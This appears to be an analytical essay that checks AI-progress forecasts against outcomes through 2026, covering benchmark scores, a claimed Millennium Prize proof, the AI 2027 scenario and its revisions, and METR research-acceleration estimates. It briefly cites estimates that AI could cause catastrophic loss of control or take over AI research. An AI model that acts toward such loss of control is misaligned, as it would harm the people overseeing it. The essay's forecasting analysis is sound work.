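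### Three scores on one coding test

LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests, and sources disagree widely about how well models have done on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems soon after the survey closed in December 2025, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. A table in Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1* appears to list no hard-problem score above 5.9%, even in March 2026.

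The two figures differ mainly because the benchmark's makers keep adding problems and report scores for separate sets. Wizwand's figure is for problems from the first quarter of 2025, and the 33% is for problems from the third. According to a note under the institute's post, the third-quarter set had 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best models before it had each solved one.

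Todd does not say which set of problems his 53% refers to. It may not be for hard problems, because *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. A model could also have scored 53% by solving 8 problems in a set of 15.

The safest outcome to use is 33%, because the institute has said the question will resolve at that level or higher even if models do worse on later sets. The experts' forecasts were therefore too low for the question as the institute worded it. It's harder to say how much they misjudged the models, because with only 15 problems, the 95% interval around 33% runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had also solved three of the problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two more.

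### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest apparent error is in research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, but nobody had formally validated the proof by 24 October, and Todd thinks validation could take several years.

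Only about eight months after that survey, LEAP's experts gave much earlier dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Part of the gap between 2054 and the late 2030s arises because the two groups differ and because LEAP's question is easier to satisfy, since it also counts substantial help.

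Experts who gave low chances argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems can take whole careers, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Experts who gave high chances cited recent progress and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. OpenAI, a rival company, made its claim about 20 months later, so he was roughly right about the timing.

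Some of the doubters thought a 2027 award was nearly impossible because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. They could win the bet even if OpenAI's proof is sound, and a reader who saw only the final score would conclude that the sceptics had been right about the technology.

Other evidence besides this proof suggests that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledge using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credit it with a substantial research contribution. Authors may have become more willing to admit using AI, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in four months. OpenAI also says its models have solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who foresaw such progress. Gary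 Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Todd's errors, and a scenario's pace

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the last 18 months of progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. By his count, about three of the projections in his own March 2025 article were on track, and three or four underestimated progress. Of his formal LEAP forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two were far too low. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but models had passed that a year earlier. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

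He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was sensible, but a forecaster who does this on every question will miss in the same direction each time, whichever trend continues, so five such misses should count as one error.

Todd argued for fast progress before he scored the forecasts, so he has a stake in the result, and one of his comparisons needs correcting. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues had told the panel that the figure was 2% in late 2024, and a later version of the underlying study raised that to 4.1%. AI use therefore grew by about 40% from the corrected starting point, while the forecasters had expected it to double.

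Lifland and colleagues have also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They first estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 they raised this to between 70% and 90%. At the newer estimate, a development that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive between summer 2027 and early 2028. At 65%, it would arrive in May 2028.

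The scenario was therefore too fast overall, but closer than most forecasts. It was too slow on revenue. Todd notes that it projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He adds that it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. The grade also covers only the part of the scenario before machines take over AI research, which it places in 2027.

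### Dates from company leaders

People who run AI companies are the main group that expected too much too soon. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. He was clearly wrong, since at the end of 2025 the best agent matched a paid professional on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged. His forecast came true late, if at all, even at the company best placed to fulfil it. But he was right about the direction, and far closer than anyone who had expected AI to do no more than autocomplete lines of code.

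In the same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That period hasn't ended. The mathematical results make the forecast seem less far-fetched than it did, but in November 2026 none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Murphy and colleagues put the lab leaders' dates for human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of these forecasts can't yet be judged wrong.

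When a company leader says something will happen in six months, Todd's rule is to expect it in six to 18. This is a useful rough correction, but he derived it from the same 18 months it describes, and leaders usually talk about products they are already building. Even if the rule works for next year's coding agents, it may fail for human-level AI, because nobody has a prototype to judge from.

At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in about 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved later, to October 2032. Forecasters postponed the date even though models had beaten expectations on one benchmark after another, presumably because they doubted that the benchmarks measured the abilities that AI still lacked.

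### When AI would match the forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to forecast as well as the best people, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who report both estimates in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, projected in October 2025 that AI would reach that level in late 2026. They based their projection on ForecastBench, a test in which models and people forecast real events.

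If ForecastBench is accepted as the test, AI has probably matched superforecasters earlier than forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system's results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', which does not prove that the two are equal. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that superforecasters still lead overall, and that their error on questions taken from prediction markets is 0.40, against 0.59 for the nearest AI entrant. It also says that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards short-term topics with plenty of data.

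Good Judgment has a reason to object because it sells the services of superforecasters, but its point about the questions is fair. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), by contrast, says language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after saying they couldn't compete. Its author works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Cowen's forecast already looks much better than Silver's, even on Good Judgment's figures.

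### Birthday parties and weddings

Most of the forecasts above concern tests with a clear score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten forecasts its author made in January about more varied tasks. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance.

By 13 August AI had clearly done two of the five easier tasks. It had played Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old, and it had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, where several systems got full marks. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, a simple story game. A short film with a coherent plot seemed close. No known AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, though each step looked feasible.

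Of the five harder tasks, AI had arguably managed one, a publishable mathematics paper. The author feels that AI has exceeded this forecast in spirit, though readers doubted that it could write up its results well enough. She also wouldn't be very surprised if, by the end of the year, AI made a film of more than ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry. There was no sign of an AI that could plan a wedding for 100 guests, and the author thinks poor reliability and judgement are the obstacle.

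If her probabilities were right, AI should complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. It had completed three or four of the ten with more than four months left, so her forecasts seem fairly accurate overall, with mathematics ahead of her forecast and logistics roughly on time. She thinks milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. She let two AI models do much of the scoring, and she admits choosing the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

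Forecasters did better on the economy as a whole. Todd and most others expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and there has been none. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The same forecaster could set the date for AI's progress in mathematics years too late and still be right about jobs. The economic forecast was easier because economies rarely change much in 18 months, but its success is still evidence against the claim that all sober people underestimated AI.

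### How much the misses prove

Many of the wrong forecasts were wrong for the same reason, so their number is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results depended mostly on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single test, the experts' view of AI is only two to four times better supported than the superforecasters', rather than the roughly 65 times that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent.

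The choice of questions also matters. Organisers need questions that an outsider can settle later, so benchmarks with automatic scoring are popular, and developers train models on the same kind of task. Questions about judgement or usefulness are harder to settle. LEAP tried one about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each answer in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported these predicted shares as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if everyone expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", the chance that "rapid" is the panel's verdict could be close to zero. Readers pointed this out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report. The flaw does not affect the benchmark forecasts.

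Past underestimates would predict future ones only if forecasters failed to learn from them, and some have learned. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his main mistakes and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Others corrected too far, such as the Metaculus forecasters who saw o3's jump and then expected a score of 65.7% on FrontierMath, which was too high. If most forecasters now extend the fast trend, a slowdown would make their forecasts too high, just as the acceleration of 2024 made earlier forecasts too low.

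The tournament results so far don't help much in judging the longest-range forecasts, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

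## How forecasters have dealt with their disagreement

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had put AGI at 2050. The two groups were predicting different things, which explains part of the gap.

### Milestones and conditions

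A superhuman AI researcher only has to beat people at AI research, whereas LEAP's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. LEAP's median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel will agree on this before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so an unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures Project's date assumes no pause, which makes it earlier.

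The project's nearest equivalent to LEAP's AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ by more than 20 years even when the definitions are similar.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy institute RAND also find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second milestone also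 requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for that. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasters who use the same measure still have to choose a threshold. Suppose they start from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the lower bound METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

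| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

A forecaster who expects fast growth but thinks AI must handle a work-year will give a later date than one who expects slow growth but thinks a work-month is enough. The required success rate also affects the date. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours, so requiring 80% adds about 2.4 doublings to the forecast, which take nine or ten months at the fast rate and about 17 months at the slow one.

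### One team's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published the revisions to its forecast dates and the reasons for them. In April 2025, *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarised the original forecast, in which coding agents would substantially speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence would arrive by early 2028. The post's subtitle already qualified the date: "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

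| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, three authors' medians | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all authors | Probably 2027 |

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind the scenario. titotal objected mainly to an option in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. It would reach a work-year in about 27 months if it started at one hour, and in about 36 if it started at one second. A system 3,600 times worse would be only nine months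 behind, so measurements of current AI have little influence on the forecast.

Replying for the team, Eli Lifland conceded some errors and changed the model, but defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. Both sides had a point. Growth has to speed up at some stage if AI is ever to match people at every task. But this doesn't justify any particular curve, and the forecast depended heavily on which curve the team chose.

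The team published a new model that December. According to Isshiki (一色), editor of the Japanese site Deep Insider, its dates were about four years later than the old model's. He attributes the later dates to limits on power, data centres and chips, which the new model treated in more detail. He had found the original scenario close to fortune-telling, but recommended using the new one as a thought experiment. In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again. By then it estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

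### From time horizons to uplift

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had less faith in time horizons as a forecasting tool. They explained that nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend would steepen, which could change the forecast enormously. titotal had made a similar complaint about this second weakness.

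Nathan Witkin had criticized the same measure in Transformer in January, for different reasons. He argued that METR's tasks were unrealistic and that the sample of people it timed was too small and biased. He quoted the AI Futures Project's description of the measure as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That description could be true even if his criticisms were right, since the alternatives might be worse.

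The team added two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. It preferred the uplift method because it was less uncertain about the level of uplift an Automated Coder would reach than about the level of revenue. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift minus one was doubling about every three and a half months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, used five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought growth was slower. Taking other people's views into account is often sensible, but it means the forecasts in this group are not independent.

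All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors called "a somewhat encouraging sign" about the robustness of their forecasts, though they remained very uncertain. The same people chose the parameters for each method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The authors also disagreed among themselves, even though they had defined the milestone carefully and assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030. For the same 10% chance, Brendan Halstead's date was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

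### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo's model forecast, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August the team had judged events to be behind the AI 2027 scenario, but it now calculated that they were five months ahead. Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

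Lifland and colleagues estimated a new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those, the superhuman researcher had arrived by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures they had kept.

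These methods rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overrate their gains, several of the methods will be wrong at once. The forecasters also tried to find out why their August model had failed, but reached no strong conclusion. They wanted to publish quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

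### Bringing opponents together

Other forecasters have tried to learn why they disagree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

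The two groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen this century and how bad it would be. Their debate was about risk, though, and people who disagree about the speed of AI progress might respond differently.

Asking a narrower question can also help. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, focuses on the possibility that AI agents automate AI research and compress many years of progress into months. People who disagree about when this will happen can still compare what they expect to follow from it. Whether it has happened is also easier to check, at least in principle, than whether AGI has arrived. METR's work at Anthropic has since produced a direct estimate of research acceleration, but forecasters still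 dispute how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

### Scenarios and warning signs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describe several ways AI could develop by 2030 rather than giving a single date. The OECD's scenarios range from stalled progress to faster progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts in a similar way, as defence planners do when they prepare for a war they consider unlikely. A government can plan for superhuman AI arriving in 2027 and for it arriving in 2050 without first settling which will happen.

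Scenarios are of limited use for planning because almost any outcome will fit one of them, and without probabilities a reader can't tell whether a stall is as likely as an acceleration. A ministry that can fund only one new programme still has to decide which future to prepare for first.

Warning signs agreed in advance can make scenarios more useful. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI is already approaching the first sign. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and horizons double every four months, a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, would come in January 2027. But these horizons are the length of METR's tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, and planners could argue that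 this doesn't count as completing real projects. "Substantially automated" is even vaguer. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, while people did much of the rest with Claude's help. Planners need to settle these definitions before AI reaches the thresholds, while nobody knows which definition will suit them.

### Carlini's wide margins

Carlini argued in March 2025 that people should be much less certain in both directions. He wouldn't be surprised if language models could do most economically useful thinking better than human experts within three to five years, or if in five years they were cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either extreme.

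Carlini argued that no known law limits what language models can do, whereas physics explains why a tall tower or a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon. Critics have proposed many limits, and models have passed one after another. He still suspected that something fundamental would stop exponential growth, because engineers usually run into unexpected problems when they scale a technology up by many orders of magnitude, but he admitted that he had no idea what it would be.

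There is a mathematical case for his caution. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25.

The second forecaster clearly knows something, but loses the whole advantage through overconfidence. Saying 70% would have scored 0.21.

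Forecasters can also use wide margins of error as an excuse for never learning anything. To avoid this, Carlini asked sceptics to write down a specific task that they thought language models could never do, or the smallest demonstration that would impress them, and to check it again in a year or two. One of his examples was learning a new board game from the rules. By December 2026, frontier models had beaten the median human player in a similar test by Epoch AI, which used an obscure card game. Another example was producing new knowledge, which he found hard to define but thought might be the last barrier he could name. AI seems to have done this in at least one field, mathematics.

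Carlini asked believers in fast progress for fewer commitments, but he described what a plateau would look like. More models would disappoint, as GPT-4.5 had, later training would add little, and investors might lose patience. Little of this had happened by late 2026. Someone who began with Carlini's margins of error could reasonably have come to expect faster progress by then, while still considering a plateau possible.

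### Reactions to METR's report

Paul Christiano's timelines shortened sharply between 2023 and 2026. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel called Christiano's timelines "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The two forecasts may not concern exactly the same milestone.

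AI's progress in mathematics influenced him as much as METR did. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more dependent on computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it. The comparison makes a sudden jump more believable, but mathematicians mostly don't need experiments, so it can't show how long machine learning researchers would have to wait for theirs.

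Christiano's estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating rose moderately in two months, from 50% to about two thirds, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), though he said the data deserved low confidence. His estimate of the danger may have changed less. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. In November he told Patel it was more like 10% than 1%, which is arguably true of 4% as well, and said it would be well above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed. In his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases to support such numbers, and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

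Others gave similar dates. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Patel, who had also moved his forecast to an earlier date, predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

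Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also thought many people were belatedly correcting an old mistake, since AI companies had been describing this pace for months, and he asked whether they had needed "three people from METR" to believe the companies. That is a fair question to anyone who had ignored the companies altogether, but METR's report was a good reason to give the companies' claims more weight. The companies had an interest in being believed, while METR took no payment and saw data that outsiders had not seen.

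Some sceptics have not changed their views. After METR's report, Naam wrote that AI Futures' original scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100. A factor of 100 is nearly seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. He thinks the gap is growing, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in every other input, and Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

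The LEAP panel's experts gave their 2050 date in April and May, months before METR published its report, so that date is not evidence that sceptics kept their views after it came out.

### Good updating or a fragile model?

Changing a forecast can reflect learning, but frequent large changes can mean that the date depends more on the model than on the world. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to the 2030s in December 2025 when it introduced a new model, so that change mostly shows how much the answer depended on the team's assumptions. Its November 2026 revision was a reasonable response to important new evidence that the team had considered unlikely.

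How far a forecaster should move depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that AI is already speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold, and then reads a report that it is. If such a report is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the forecaster should raise the 4% to 17%. A ratio of 20 would raise it to 45%, and a ratio of 100 to 81%. A ratio of 100 seems too high, given METR's own wide range for the total acceleration.

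A large revision can still make sense if the forecaster already doubted the model that produced the 4%. Someone who privately thought the chance was 30% would need a likelihood ratio of only about five to reach 68%. Lifland and his co-authors had always adjusted their model's output with their own judgement, so they may have been less surprised than the 4% suggests. But readers can't easily check private doubts, and in August the authors had written that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved.

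Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ord's lower estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, combined with METR's guess about AI's share, would put AI's contribution at about 1.32, barely above Greenblatt's range. That would justify a much smaller change of dates. If better evidence supports the lower figure, the team's next revision will be informative. Forecasters who moved their dates by years because of the 1.7 figure should then be willing to move them most of the way back.
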